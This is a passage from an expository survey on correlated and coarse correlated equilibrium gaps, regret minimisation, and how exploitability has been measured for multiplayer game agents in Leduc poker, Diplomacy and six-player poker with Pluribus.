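which is the expression inside the CCE gap. The maximum over a′ is player i's average external regret, the kind that compares past play with one fixed action. The CCE gap of the players' past play is therefore the sum of their average external regrets, with negative ones counted as 0. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, use the same identity to express regret in terms of average joint play.

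For example, suppose two drivers meet 20 times without a light. Driver 1 goes alone 8 times, driver 2 goes alone once, and both wait 11 times. Driver 1 earned 8. Always going would have earned 19 and lost 10 in one crash, for a total of 9. Driver 1's average regret is therefore (9 − 8)/20, or 0.05. This equals the CCE gap of the faulty light because the light produced these outcomes in the same proportions.

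Similarly, the CE gap is the sum of the players' average swap regrets. Player i's average swap regret is the total improvement per round if, for each action player i played, we replace it with the best single alternative in all the rounds where it was played.

If every player uses an algorithm that drives average external regret to zero, the CCE gap goes to zero in any game, with any number of players. If the algorithms also drive swap regret to zero, the CE gap goes to zero too. The players don't need a traffic light during training because their shared history of play can correlate their actions, as MacQueen and Wright explain. According to Gibson, regret matching, the rule that CFR applies at each information set, keeps a player's average external regret after T rounds below the range of the player's payoffs times √(number of actions / T). At the crossing, the range is 11 and there are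 two actions, so after a million rounds each driver's average regret is below 0.016.

The conditions for a CE or CCE are linear in σ, so linear programming can find a solution if the payoff table is small enough to store. No comparable method is known for Nash equilibria, which are PPAD-hard to find. Part of the reason is that a Nash equilibrium requires independent strategies, so its conditions contain products of the players' probabilities.

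Swap regret is harder to reduce than external regret when players have many actions. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) compares two kinds of algorithm for a player with N actions. One reaches an average swap regret of ε in roughly N/ε² rounds. The other needs (log N)^(1/ε) rounds, ignoring smaller factors. In a game with several moves, N is the number of complete plans, which can be exponential in the size of the player's decision tree, so the first bound is too large to be useful. The second bound is polynomial in the size of the tree for any fixed ε, but its exponent grows as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.01 the exponent is around 100, so the second kind of algorithm is practical only for rough approximations.

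### Taking the signal away

A low gap describes the players' joint play, which may no longer be close to equilibrium when they lose the signal. A player's marginal strategy is that player's part of the joint distribution, played without the correlation. In the traffic-light equilibrium, each driver's marginal strategy is to go with probability 1/2.

If both drivers use their marginal strategies, they no longer take turns. Each of the four outcomes has probability 1/4, so each driver averages (−10 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = −2.25. Either could gain 2.25 by always waiting, so NashConv is 4.5. In the earlier examples, self-play failed because the agents had learned different equilibria. Here the drivers do badly even though both strategies come from the same equilibrium.

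Obeying the light doesn't protect a driver if the other driver ignores it. A driver who obeys the light against someone who always goes crashes on every green light, for an average payoff of −5. That is 5.5 less than in the equilibrium, where both gaps are 0.

A marginal strategy can even be strictly dominated, meaning that some other strategy earns more whatever the opponent does. Gibson gives an example of play without regret in which this is true of the average strategy. The same can happen in a game where two players each choose between two actions, and both earn 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. The first player also has a safe third action that always earns 0.6 for that player and 0 for the other. If they alternate together between the first two actions, both earn 1 every round, and the CE gap is 0. But the first player's marginal strategy is to choose each of the first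 two actions half the time. Without coordination, this earns 0.5 whichever action the opponent chooses, which is less than the 0.6 from the safe action.

In some games, players can gain little or nothing by deviating from the marginal strategies of a CCE. MacQueen and Wright prove that in constant-sum polymatrix games, which consist of separate two-player games, the marginal strategies of any exact CCE form a Nash equilibrium. If an n-player game's payoffs are within δ of such a game, no player can gain more than 2(n + 1)δ by deviating from these strategies. Gibson proves a similar result for two-player games whose total payoff is always within δ of zero. If both players' average regrets are at most ε, their average strategies form a 2(ε + δ)-Nash equilibrium. In the drivers' game, however, the payoffs in a crash total −20, so δ is 20 and the bound is 40 even with no regret. That bound is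 uninformative because no driver could ever gain more than 11.

### Can learners settle on bad actions?

In Gibson's three-action game, C earns 1 less than B whatever the column player does. The device recommends C a quarter of the time, yet the CCE gap is 0. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that a CCE can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions. In one of their examples, two players try to match on one of two actions, each of which has an inferior copy. Suppose matching earns 1 and using a copy lowers a player's payoff by 0.1. If a shared coin tells both players which copy to use, they always match and earn 0.9 each. A player who commits to one action in advance matches only half the time and earns at most 0.5, so neither player would opt out beforehand and the CCE gap is 0. The CE gap is 0.2 because each player could gain 0.1 by using the original action instead of the recommended copy.

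An exact CE never recommends a strictly dominated action, because the player would switch on seeing it. But Wang and colleagues cite a result that an approximate CE can consist entirely of iteratively dominated actions, which become dominated once the players have ruled out other dominated actions. To rule this out, the error must be as small as about 2⁻ᴬ, where A is the number of actions. With 30 actions, that is around a billionth.

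It is less clear whether learning algorithms end up playing such actions. MacQueen and Wright write that algorithms without external regret play strictly dominated strategies with vanishing probability, citing a later work by Gibson. But the theorem in Gibson's 2013 paper covers only algorithms that stop playing an action when its total regret is negative and lower than another action's. Regret matching meets this condition if it also avoids such actions when no regret is positive. In the matching game, a copy's total regret falls behind the original's by 0.1 every round. The original's regret grows at most in proportion to √T, so the copy's regret eventually stays negative and the player stops playing the copy. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that a broad class of similar algorithms also avoids strictly dominated actions in two-player games.

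Having no regret isn't enough to rule out dominated actions. An algorithm could alternate between the two inferior copies as long as its opponent does the same, and switch to regret matching if the opponent ever deviates. Its average regret would go to zero against every opponent, but in self-play it would use dominated actions forever, so MacQueen and Wright's statement is too broad.

Gibson's theorem also puts no limit on how long the elimination takes, so it is compatible with a finding, cited by Wang and colleagues, that standard algorithms are prone to settling on iteratively dominated actions. Wang and colleagues give algorithms that find approximate CEs and CCEs without such actions. The number of samples these algorithms need grows only polynomially with the number of players. They start from a single acceptable combination of actions, because identifying all the acceptable actions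 first would take exponentially many samples.

### Measuring the gaps in larger games

Marris and colleagues developed Joint Policy-Space Response Oracles (JPSRO) to find these equilibria in games with several moves. It extends the 2017 method of Lanctot and colleagues, in which agents train against a mixture of earlier agents:

1. Start with one complete strategy for each player.
2. Work out the average payoffs for every combination of the strategies found so far.
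3. Find a CE or CCE of the resulting table.
4. For each player, find a best response to this distribution in the full game. To reach a CE, do this separately for each recommended strategy.
5. Add the new strategies and return to step 2. Stop when no best response gains anything.

The procedure must eventually stop because the game has finitely many deterministic strategies, but it can take exponential time. It returns a set of strategies for each player and a distribution over their combinations. The distribution is necessary because independent strategies can't correlate the players' actions the way a traffic light does.

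The experiments compared several ways of choosing a distribution in step 3. Marris and colleagues used games small enough to compute best responses exactly and stopped each run after six hours. In three-player Kuhn poker, several methods, including one designed to approximate Nash equilibria, brought the CCE gap to zero within numerical precision. The correlated methods therefore had no particular advantage in this game.

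Trade Comm was a harder test. Two players each receive one of three items in secret, exchange one message each and then privately propose a trade. Both earn 1 if their proposals are compatible and 0 otherwise, so they have to agree on what the messages mean. Every method that used an exact CCE found the best possible result. Of the older methods, most made no progress, but α-Rank did unexpectedly well.

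In the third game, Sheriff, a smuggler decides whether to carry contraband and offers bribes to a sheriff, who can accept a bribe or search the cargo. A mistaken search costs the sheriff compensation. JPSRO found the highest total payoff possible under each type of equilibrium:

| | Smuggler | Sheriff |
|---|---|---|
| **Best CCE** | 13.64 | 2.0 |
| **Best CE** | 0.82 | 0.0 |

The CCE gives a far higher payoff because players must accept or reject it before seeing their instructions, so it can include instructions that a player would want to disobey on seeing them. A payoff of 13.64 for the smuggler is realistic only if the players can commit in advance to following their instructions.

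Marris and colleagues report the players' average payoffs beside the gaps because an equilibrium can still have low payoffs. In Sheriff, one method always chose a CCE with the highest total payoff over the strategies found so far. It converged to an equilibrium, but not the best one.

The traffic light shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a faulty light shows green to both drivers in 4% of meetings and to each driver alone in 48%. Over all meetings, a driver who goes on green gains 0.48 from clear crossings and loses 0.40 in crashes, which is still better than always waiting. Going on red always causes a crash, so neither driver gains by disobeying the light. The CE gap is therefore 0, as it was for the working light, but each driver's average payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.08.

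### Ratings from deviation gains

The gaps lose information by replacing negative gains with zero. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the negative values to rate strategies. It selects the CCE that makes the largest gain from any fixed deviation as small as possible, then does the same for the remaining deviations. A strategy's rating is what a player would gain by committing to it instead of following this equilibrium, so it is never above zero. In the traffic-lights game, the selected equilibrium is the fair coin toss, and the ratings are −0.5 for waiting and −5 for going.

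These ratings don't change if someone adds copies of a strategy. This is useful for comparing language models, because an average score depends on how many similar questions a benchmark contains, so a developer could raise a model's score by submitting many questions the model answers well. The 2025 paper is the first to provide such a rating for games with any number of players and any payoffs. It treats evaluation as a three-player game. Two players each choose a model, a third chooses a task, and each model player earns the difference between the two models' scores on the task. The third player earns the size of that difference, so it prefers tasks that separate the models.

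GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first place on August 2024 results for 18 Livebench tasks. Each was strong on a different kind of task. Averages and Elo ratings gave almost the same results and did not produce this tie. The tie is reasonable if users' needs are unknown, but someone who knows which tasks matter would do better to look at the scores for those tasks.

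The same paper uses the CCE gap to test whether deviation ratings help improve a population of strategies. The experiment started with eight random strategies per player and repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. After each round, the researchers measured the CCE gap in the full game, where players could deviate to strategies outside the population. In a zero-sum game, selecting by average payoff and selecting by deviation rating both reduced the gap. In a game that wasn't zero-sum, only selecting by deviation rating did. Players' average payoffs changed about equally under both methods, so the lower gap did not come with a higher payoff.

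## What has been measured in multiplayer poker and Diplomacy?

Researchers can measure best-response gains exactly in three-player poker with a deck of only a few cards. For Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, they have only lower bounds, which they get by training programs to look for weaknesses or by inviting people to do so.

### Three-player Leduc poker

CFR, the self-play method that reduces regret at each decision, is not guaranteed to approach a Nash equilibrium with three players, so researchers have to measure how close it gets. Abou Risk and Szafron (2010) did this for three-player Kuhn and Leduc poker in *Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agents*. In their Leduc game, each player puts in 1 chip and gets one card from an eight-card deck with two cards of each of four ranks. The players bet in units of 2 chips, then the dealer turns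 up a shared card and they bet again in units of 4. Each round allows at most two bets, so nobody can lose more than 13 chips in a hand.

Abou Risk and Szafron ran CFR for 100 million iterations to produce a strategy for each seat. They then fixed two of the strategies and used CFR again to find a good reply for the third player, and repeated this for the other two seats. They counted the profile as an ε-Nash equilibrium if the replies gained no more than a small ε, averaged over the seats. Of the Kuhn and Leduc strategies, only the Kuhn ones met this test. MacQueen and Wright give the Leduc average as 0.130, which is one per cent of the most a player can lose in a hand.

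Researchers came to believe that CFR doesn't find a useful approximate equilibrium in this game. MacQueen and Wright found otherwise when they trained strategies for their polymatrix test:

| Algorithm | Iterations | Gain from switching, chips per hand | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR, 2010 | 100,000,000 | 0.130 | Approximate replies, average over seats |
| CFR, 2023 | 10,000 | At most 0.017 | Exact best responses, largest gain of any player |
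| CFR+, 2023 | 1,000 | At most 0.013 | Exact best responses, largest gain of any player |

The CFR figure covers 30 runs and the figure for CFR+, a faster variant, covers 900. These are certificates. In none of those profiles could a player gain more than 0.017 chips per hand by switching alone, however clever the new strategy. (They don't cover two players who switch together, and colluders won at least 0.12 chips per hand in similar Leduc games.)

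MacQueen and Wright don't explain why their figures are so much lower. The difference in method can't be the reason, because it would raise their figures, if anything. An approximate reply never gains more than the best response, and an average over seats never exceeds the largest gain, so the 2010 strategies would probably have looked even more exploitable under the 2023 method.

A more promising explanation is that 10,000 iterations did better than 100 million because CFR with three players can get worse as it continues, as it did in Ganzfried's tests on five-card Kuhn poker. If Leduc poker behaves similarly, the 2010 run may have come close to an equilibrium early on and then moved away from it.

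The iterations may also have involved different amounts of computation, since some versions of CFR sample a single deal each time instead of going through all of them. There are 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 ways to deal the three private cards and the shared one. If the 2010 program sampled, its 100 million iterations amounted to about 60,000 passes through the deals. That is still six times as many as in 2023, so too little computation seems an unlikely cause, although sampling adds noise. One of the programs could also contain an error. Running the newer program for far longer, with exact checks along the way, would test the drift explanation.

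### How far exact checks reach

Ganzfried and Sandholm showed in 2008 and 2009 that a form of real tournament poker is small enough to check. They studied three-player no-limit Texas hold'em in which each player can only fold or "jam" (bet all remaining chips). They computed strategies with extensions of fictitious play, which can fail to converge with three players, so they checked afterwards how much a player could still gain by deviating.

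For the profile it tests, this check is as good as a convergence theorem, because it doesn't matter how the strategies were found. Abou Risk and Szafron note that the restricted betting keeps the game fairly small and best responses easy to compute, which made the check feasible. It covers only deviations that the restricted game allows, so it doesn't bound what a player could gain with a small raise.

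Three-player limit hold'em, with its normal betting rounds, has about 10²⁴ states. Abou Risk and Szafron found even a simplified version too large for the jam/fold approach. Instead, they entered two CFR agents in the three-player event of the 2009 Computer Poker Competition, and the agents finished first and second. That shows the agents were better than the other entrants, but it gives no upper bound on how much a player who studied them could win.

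Gibson's later result on dominated actions, which MacQueen and Wright cite, also covers CFR. In poker, it rules out blunders such as folding an unbeatable hand, but it doesn't determine how often to bluff. It also can't replace a measured gap. Neither action in the odd-one-out game is dominated, so the result excludes no profile of that game, including (T, H, H), where one player could gain 2.

The enlarged Kuhn games in which Ganzfried brought the largest gain below 0.0001 are still tiny, with only 24 information sets per player in the six-card version. Ganzfried writes that three-player Leduc poker is too large to store in the form the algorithm requires. MacQueen and Wright could still check their Leduc strategies exactly by computing one player's best response at a time.

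### Six fixed players and one learner

Diplomacy is far too large for exact checks. Each player controls a country on a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and the first to hold 18 wins. On each turn, players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, then reveal them simultaneously. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs the support of another unit, which can belong to a different player. In the "no-press" variant that researchers have mostly used, players can't talk to each other.

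Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, estimate that Diplomacy has between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal combinations of orders per turn. They also explain that success in multiplayer poker may not carry over to Diplomacy, where two-player situations are rare and alliances are crucial, because poker players often fold early until only two are left and the rules forbid collusion.

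Nobody can compute a best response in Diplomacy, but a program can try to learn one if the other six players are copies of a bot that has stopped learning. Each copy chooses its orders with fixed probabilities in any given position, so the program faces a one-player problem, which ordinary reinforcement learning is designed for. If the bots kept learning, those probabilities would change while the program was trying to learn them.

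*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) used this method to look for weaknesses in a bot called SearchBot. An outright winner scores 1. In a draw, each player's score is the square of its number of supply centres divided by the sum of all players' squares. The seven scores add up to 1, so seven copies of one bot average 1/7, or 14.3%, across the seven countries.

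Gray and colleagues define exploitability as the mean best-response gain. This equals a best responder's average score across the countries minus 14.3 percentage points, the average score among seven players. If an exploiter averages 54%, the mean gain is at least 39.7 points and NashConv is at least 7 × 0.397, or about 2.8. That is nearly three times the total score available in a game, which is possible because NashConv adds up gains that the seven players couldn't all make at once.

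### SearchBot and its imitation

SearchBot starts from a "blueprint", a neural network trained to imitate human players in 46,148 online games. On each turn, it lists the orders the blueprint considers most likely for each player, then runs regret matching on them to find an approximate equilibrium for the turn, assuming everyone will follow the blueprint afterwards. In 116 anonymous games on a Diplomacy website, its average score was 26.6%, and it ranked 17th of 901 players. Gray and colleagues point out that such a result doesn't show how well a bot would do once other players had adapted to it.

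An exploiter trained against six copies of the blueprint scored at least 54%. SearchBot was too slow to train against directly, taking at least a minute per turn even at its fastest settings. A second exploiter instead trained against a network that had learned to imitate SearchBot's moves in self-play games. This clone plays almost instantly, and the exploiter scored at least 42% against six copies of it.

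Gray and colleagues believe that SearchBot is almost certainly far less exploitable than the clone. This is plausible because the clone is weaker and makes copying errors that an exploiter can learn to use. An exploiter can also steer the game into positions that never came up in SearchBot's games against itself. SearchBot would analyse these positions afresh, while the clone would have to extrapolate from the games it was trained on.

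But the 42% doesn't bound SearchBot's exploitability in either direction. It isn't a lower bound, because the exploiter trained against a clone, and what it learned might fail against SearchBot itself. Gray and colleagues suggest that 42% is likely an upper bound on what a similar learning program would score against SearchBot. Even if they are right, it isn't an upper bound on exploitability, because a better exploiter might score more. Playing the finished exploiter against six real SearchBots would give a valid lower bound, and would take far fewer games than training.

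Gray and colleagues measured the gap inside the small game that SearchBot solves on each turn. With a total score of 1, the seven players' gains after 256 iterations added up to 0.00065 on the first turn tested and 0.014 on the second. Strategies from two separate runs also combined well, so copies of SearchBot don't seem to settle on incompatible equilibria within a turn.

These figures are like the exploitability of a poker strategy in a simplified version of poker. They leave out every order that isn't on the list and any departure from the blueprint on later turns. Gray and colleagues found positions late in the game, when players control many units, in which the list contained no orders that could have prevented a loss.

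### Two champions against six bots

Gray and colleagues also invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to look for weaknesses in the bots. In each game, one human played against six copies of the same bot. They played 35 games against each bot, five as each country, and averaged 39.1% against DipNet (an earlier program that imitates human play), 22.5% against the blueprint and 5.7% against SearchBot.

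The humans faced SearchBot last with each country, after practising that country in ten games against weaker bots. They still scored well below 14.3%, which is strong evidence that SearchBot is hard for people to beat. However, the champions' 5.7% gives only a negative lower bound on the mean best-response gain, which is no more informative than zero because that gain can't be negative.

The champions' average also comes entirely from their five games as France, where they scored 40%; they scored nothing in the other 30. They may have found a real weakness or been lucky. Human players on the website average about 17% as France. If the 40% came from two outright wins, a player who wins 17% of games would win at least two out of five about 20% of the time.

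More games as France would have been useful because the best-response gap depends on the country with the largest gain. A bot that is seriously weak only against France could have a large best-response gap but a modest mean gain.

### The exploiter affects the result

Anthony and colleagues tested agents that had improved on human-like play by repeatedly learning to beat earlier versions of themselves. On each turn, each of their exploiters sampled some possible orders for itself and a few sets of orders for the six opponents, then chose whichever of its own orders led to the best positions on average, as estimated by a neural network. This method didn't need a long training run.

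A "neutral" exploiter took its candidate orders from a model of human play and its position estimates from an unrelated training run. A stronger exploiter also used the candidate orders and position estimates of the agent under attack. The table shows how far each exploiter's share of the total score exceeded an even share. The IBR agent was trained by responding to its own latest version, and the FPPI-1 and FPPI-2 agents were trained by forms of fictitious play.

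| Agent | Neutral, 1 sample | Neutral, 4 samples | Strongest, 1 sample | Strongest, 4 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **IBR** | 0.008 | 0.129 | 0.160 | 0.341 |
| **FPPI-1** | 0.107 | 0.262 | 0.177 | 0.364 |
| **FPPI-2** | 0.021 | 0.140 | 0.223 | 0.411 |

With one sample of the opponents' orders, the neutral exploiter gained only 0.008 against IBR, with a margin of error of 0.009. The strongest exploiter gained 0.341 against the same agent, which corresponds to a score of about 48%. A researcher who had run only the first test might have concluded that IBR had no weakness.

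The choice of exploiter changes how the agents rank. FPPI-2 looks much safer than FPPI-1 against the neutral exploiter but less safe against the strongest. The choice also affects whether training seems to help. Anthony and colleagues report that training reduced the neutral exploiter's gains but made little difference to the strongest exploit they found. They suggest using the neutral test to measure progress towards human level, because people could exploit earlier Diplomacy programs after only a few games.

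Anthony and colleagues studied the same sampling method in Colonel Blotto, a game small enough for exact measurement. Each player divides coins among several fields, and whoever places the most coins on a field wins it. The aim is to win the most fields. In versions with four and five players, fictitious play with sampled responses reduced the CCE gap to 0.3 or less. Fictitious play with exact best responses was still more than three times as far from equilibrium after six hours. But the sampled method eventually stopped improving, and in smaller versions the exact method overtook it.

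### Bots that unite against a stranger

Anthony and colleagues also warn that agents could do well on an exploitability test without being good at Diplomacy. The agents could all play agreed moves and unite against anyone who did something else, so a lone exploiter, even a perfect one, would face six coordinated enemies and score badly. In the extreme case, no player could gain by deviating, and the profile would be a true Nash equilibrium with a NashConv of 0. But one of these agents among six strangers would have no allies and would keep playing moves that made sense only among its copies.

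*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) reports results that look somewhat like this, although its agents didn't set out to punish strangers. In it, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play, with no human games. These are average scores for one agent playing against six copies of another:

| One player | Six opponents | Score of the one player |
|---|---|---|
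| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

A lone SearchBot loses badly to six DORAs, but a lone DORA also does worse than average among SearchBots, and even among DORAs from another training run. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that separate runs may reach different equilibria. In Diplomacy, a support order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports, so an agent with different habits fails to coordinate with the others.

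None of the opponents in this table had trained to exploit the six agents they faced. The low scores against DORA therefore show only that these opponents hadn't learned to play with it, not that DORA is hard to exploit.

### Trained exploiters in the two-player version

Bakhtin and colleagues trained exploiters, but only for a two-player version in which France plays Austria. In that version, an even score is 50%, and exploitability has its full two-player meaning.

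DORA is stronger than the best human players of this version. It won 87% of 26 games against top players, or 78% after a correction for luck, although its opponents could practise against it as often as they liked beforehand. It was still easy for trained programs to exploit:

| Exploiter | Score against DORA | Score against DORA with extra search |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 77.0% | Not tested |
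| DORA's own training method, adapted to find a best response | 90.5% | 85.8% |
| The same, but learning only to evaluate positions | 65.7% | 60.5% |

The standard method was the one Gray and colleagues had used for the seven-player game. This time, Bakhtin and colleagues made the training fast enough to use the real agent instead of an imitation, so the scores give valid lower bounds on DORA's own exploitability. Replacing the standard method with one adapted from DORA's own training raised the exploiter's score from 77.0% to 90.5%, which raised the lower bound from 27 to 40 percentage points.

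Bakhtin and colleagues don't find it surprising that an agent can be both superhuman and exploitable. In Go, too, one superhuman program can beat another almost every time. Exploiting a fixed agent is also easier than building one that is hard to exploit, because the exploiter needs only one strategy that works, while the agent has to balance the probabilities of its actions so that no strategy works against it.

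The "extra search" in the table lets DORA look for orders during play beyond those its network proposes. This reduced the best exploiter's score from 90.5% to 85.8%, so the exploiter was evidently benefiting in part from good orders that DORA's network had overlooked.

### What does a failed exploiter show?

Results against SearchBot, a Diplomacy agent, help show how much weight to give a failed attempt to exploit an agent. Gray and colleagues described SearchBot in 2020 as "unexploitable by expert humans", and in their experiments no player averaged above 14.3% against six copies of it. A year later, Bakhtin and colleagues' new agent, HumanDNVI-NPU, scored 36.3% against six SearchBots. It had learned from human games and then from self-play, with no training aimed at SearchBot.

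A best response to six SearchBots scores at least as much as any other strategy, so this ordinary match gives a lower bound on SearchBot's exploitability. Assuming that SearchBot played at comparable settings in both studies, the mean gain is at least 22 points and NashConv is at least 1.5. The weakness was presumably there when the champions played, but they didn't find it.

The same pattern appears with the other bots. The table compares the champions' scores with the highest score by any program in the two studies:

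| Six copies of | Champions | Best program |
|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 39.1% | 67.3% |
| Blueprint | 22.5% | 69.3% |
| SearchBot | 5.7% | 36.3% |

The best program against DipNet and the blueprint was Gray and colleagues' BRBot, which chooses the best order for the current turn by assuming that all the other players follow the blueprint. Comparing its results with the champions' is slightly unfair to the champions, because DipNet and the blueprint chose their moves less randomly in BRBot's games, which made them easier to predict. But the trained exploiter scored its 54% against the blueprint at the same randomness setting that the champions faced. At that setting, the two champions gained about 8 points over an even score, and the exploiter gained at least 40.

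The programs exploited the blueprint and DipNet about equally easily, even though the champions' results suggest that the blueprint is far harder to exploit. Human testers are good at finding weaknesses that other humans would find, so their results are useful for a bot that will play against people. But their failure to exploit a bot is poor evidence that it would withstand a program that can play millions of training games or calculate with the bot's own probabilities.

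A certificate requires an argument that covers every possible deviation. In three-player Leduc poker, the linear program optimizes over all of a player's strategies, so it finds the largest gain that any deviation can achieve. In Diplomacy, the exploiters try only a minute fraction of the possible strategies, so their failures, however many, cannot prove that no profitable deviation exists.

An exploiter's failure is only weak evidence that a strategy is hard to exploit unless researchers know the exploiter can find weaknesses that do exist. They can check this by testing it on a bot with a known weakness, or in a game small enough to compare its gain with that of an exact best response. The champions' games against the blueprint were in effect such a test, and the champions won at most a fifth of the possible gain.

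## Why could Pluribus not be certified as unexploitable?

In 2019, Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Nobody has found an upper bound on how much an opponent could win from it. Its training method doesn't guarantee an equilibrium, and the game is far too large to measure the best-response gains exactly. Even if every gain were zero, a single copy of Pluribus could still lose money against five players using other strategies.

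### How Pluribus chooses a bet

Each player starts a hand with 10,000 chips. Two players put in forced bets of 50 and 100 chips, called the small and big blinds, and everyone gets two private cards. The dealer turns up shared cards between the four rounds of betting. "No-limit" means players can bet any amount up to all their chips.

Brown and Sandholm first used self-play to compute a blueprint, a rough strategy for the whole game. Their version of CFR samples hands at random instead of working through the entire game tree. The computation took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent.

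Computing Pluribus's blueprint strategy required simplifying the game. The blueprint allows at most 14 raise sizes at any decision and treats similar hands as identical. In the last betting round, a player's own cards and the shared cards can form about 2.4 billion strategically different combinations. According to the supplement to *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019), the blueprint sorts these into 200 groups, an average of about 12 million combinations each.

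Pluribus normally follows the blueprint in the first betting round. In later rounds, it searches for a better strategy during play by running CFR on a smaller game that begins at the start of the current round. Each search takes between 1 and 33 seconds. This smaller game still omits most bet sizes, but it no longer lumps different hands together in the current round.

Early in a hand, when several players may still be involved, searching to the end would take too long, so Pluribus stops partway. Chess programs also stop early and estimate the value of the positions they reach. With hidden information, this can produce a strategy that is easy to exploit, as Brown and Sandholm show with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player chooses in secret before the second. Suppose the first player looks one move ahead and assumes that the second will choose each action a third of the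 time. All three actions then appear to be worth 0, so the first player might always choose rock, and a second player who noticed this would always choose paper.

To avoid such lopsided strategies, Pluribus lets every player in the search choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand. One is the blueprint, and the other three are versions of it that fold more, call more or raise more. If an opponent could profit from raising more against some strategy, the search will tend to move away from that strategy. But these are only a tiny sample of the ways a real opponent could play.

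Pluribus doesn't adapt to its opponents' habits, so an exploiter would face a fixed target.

### The matches against professionals

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats. In the first, one copy played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. The professionals split $50,000 based on their results. In the second, one professional played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson played in this format in the published experiment. Facebook AI (2019), which developed Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon University, later added a result for Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player in the world at this form of poker.

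The table gives average winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). A player who folded every hand would lose about 250.

| One player | Five opponents | Hands | Average of the one player | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluribus | Professionals | 10,000 | +48 | 25 |
| Elias | Pluribus | 5,000 | −40 | 22 |
| Ferguson | Pluribus | 5,000 | −25 | 20 |
| Loeliger | Pluribus | 5,000 | −5 | 10 |

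These figures include a correction for luck called AIVAT. When Pluribus gets strong cards, for example, AIVAT subtracts an estimate of what they are worth. It also takes into account how likely Pluribus was to choose other actions, and what Pluribus would have done with other cards. The correction doesn't favour either side on average, and it cuts the variance by a factor of about nine. Without it, the standard error in the first match would have been about 75 mbb, which is larger than the win.

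A win rate of 48 mbb is very high by professional standards, but the estimate is imprecise. A break-even player would have a 2.8% chance of doing at least this well, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 97 mbb. The professionals played 13 hands beyond the planned 10,000, and including those hands would have raised the average from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb.

Elias and Ferguson together lost an average of about 32 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 15, which is also unlikely to be luck. Loeliger's small loss could easily be luck, since it is compatible with anything from a loss of about 25 mbb per hand to a win of about 15.

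The second format, like the Diplomacy champions' games against six copies of SearchBot, is closer to a test of exploitability. All three professionals lost, so the lower bound on the mean best-response gain stays at zero here too. The first format instead shows that Pluribus can win money from strangers who are very good at poker.

Neither format tested Pluribus against opponents who worked together. Brown and Sandholm told the professionals not to collude, which is against the rules of poker, and hid their identities from one another. The copies of Pluribus couldn't deliberately collude either, because they had no information about who their opponents were.

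### Training without a guarantee

With six players, low regret in CFR doesn't guarantee a Nash equilibrium when the players act independently, without the correlation their strategies had during training. Any bound on regret would also apply only to the simplified game, which allows few bet sizes and groups similar hands together.

Brown and Sandholm say in the supplement that, for this reason, CFR's average strategy has no theoretical advantage over its latest one in six-player poker. When Pluribus searches during play, it uses the strategy from the final iteration because the average can still include some poor actions. They acknowledge that this could make Pluribus more exploitable, but they think the final strategy is too unpredictable for anyone to exploit in practice. They don't report a measurement of this.

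The search also has a weakness that doesn't depend on the number of players. Pluribus has to estimate which cards its opponents might hold without access to their strategies, so it assumes that they have played as it would have in their position. Researchers call this unsafe search, because an opponent who plays differently can make the estimates wrong. Even in two-player zero-sum games, unsafe search sometimes produces highly exploitable strategies.

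Safe search methods exist for two-player zero-sum games, but Brown and Sandholm report that these methods usually do worse head-to-head than careful unsafe search, which is also about four times faster in six-player poker. They tried to limit the risk of unsafe search by starting every search at the beginning of the current betting round instead of at the latest decision, so that it could account for opponents having played differently earlier in the round.

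### Checking the finished strategy

The lack of a guarantee wouldn't matter if the finished strategy passed an exact check, like the one Ganzfried and Sandholm ran for a restricted form of tournament poker. For Pluribus, that check would require finding a best response to five copies of it from every seat.

Calculating Pluribus's exact exploitability is far beyond any computer. It is already intractable for two-player no-limit hold'em, as *Approximate exploitability* notes, and every extra player makes the game exponentially larger. Checking the blueprint inside its own simplified game would be easier, but real opponents can bet amounts that the simplified game leaves out.

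Writing down the strategy to be checked would also be hard. After the first betting round, Pluribus's strategy is whatever its search returns, so finding out what it would do in a new position means running the search. The search samples at random, so two runs on the same position can give somewhat different action probabilities.

The result of a search can even depend on the cards Pluribus holds. If an opponent bets an amount that the search didn't include, Pluribus adds that bet and searches again. It keeps the probabilities of the actions it has already taken fixed for its actual hand, but not for the other hands it might have held. After such a bet, describing its full strategy at one decision could therefore take more than a thousand searches, one for each possible hand.

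The remaining option is to train an exploiter. Pluribus took about 20 seconds per hand when playing copies of itself, so a million training hands would take around 230 days on one machine. A thousand machines could play them in six hours, which a large laboratory could afford. But outsiders can't test the original program this way, because Brown and Sandholm withheld the code, citing the risk of releasing it when people play poker for money. They published pseudocode for the main components instead.

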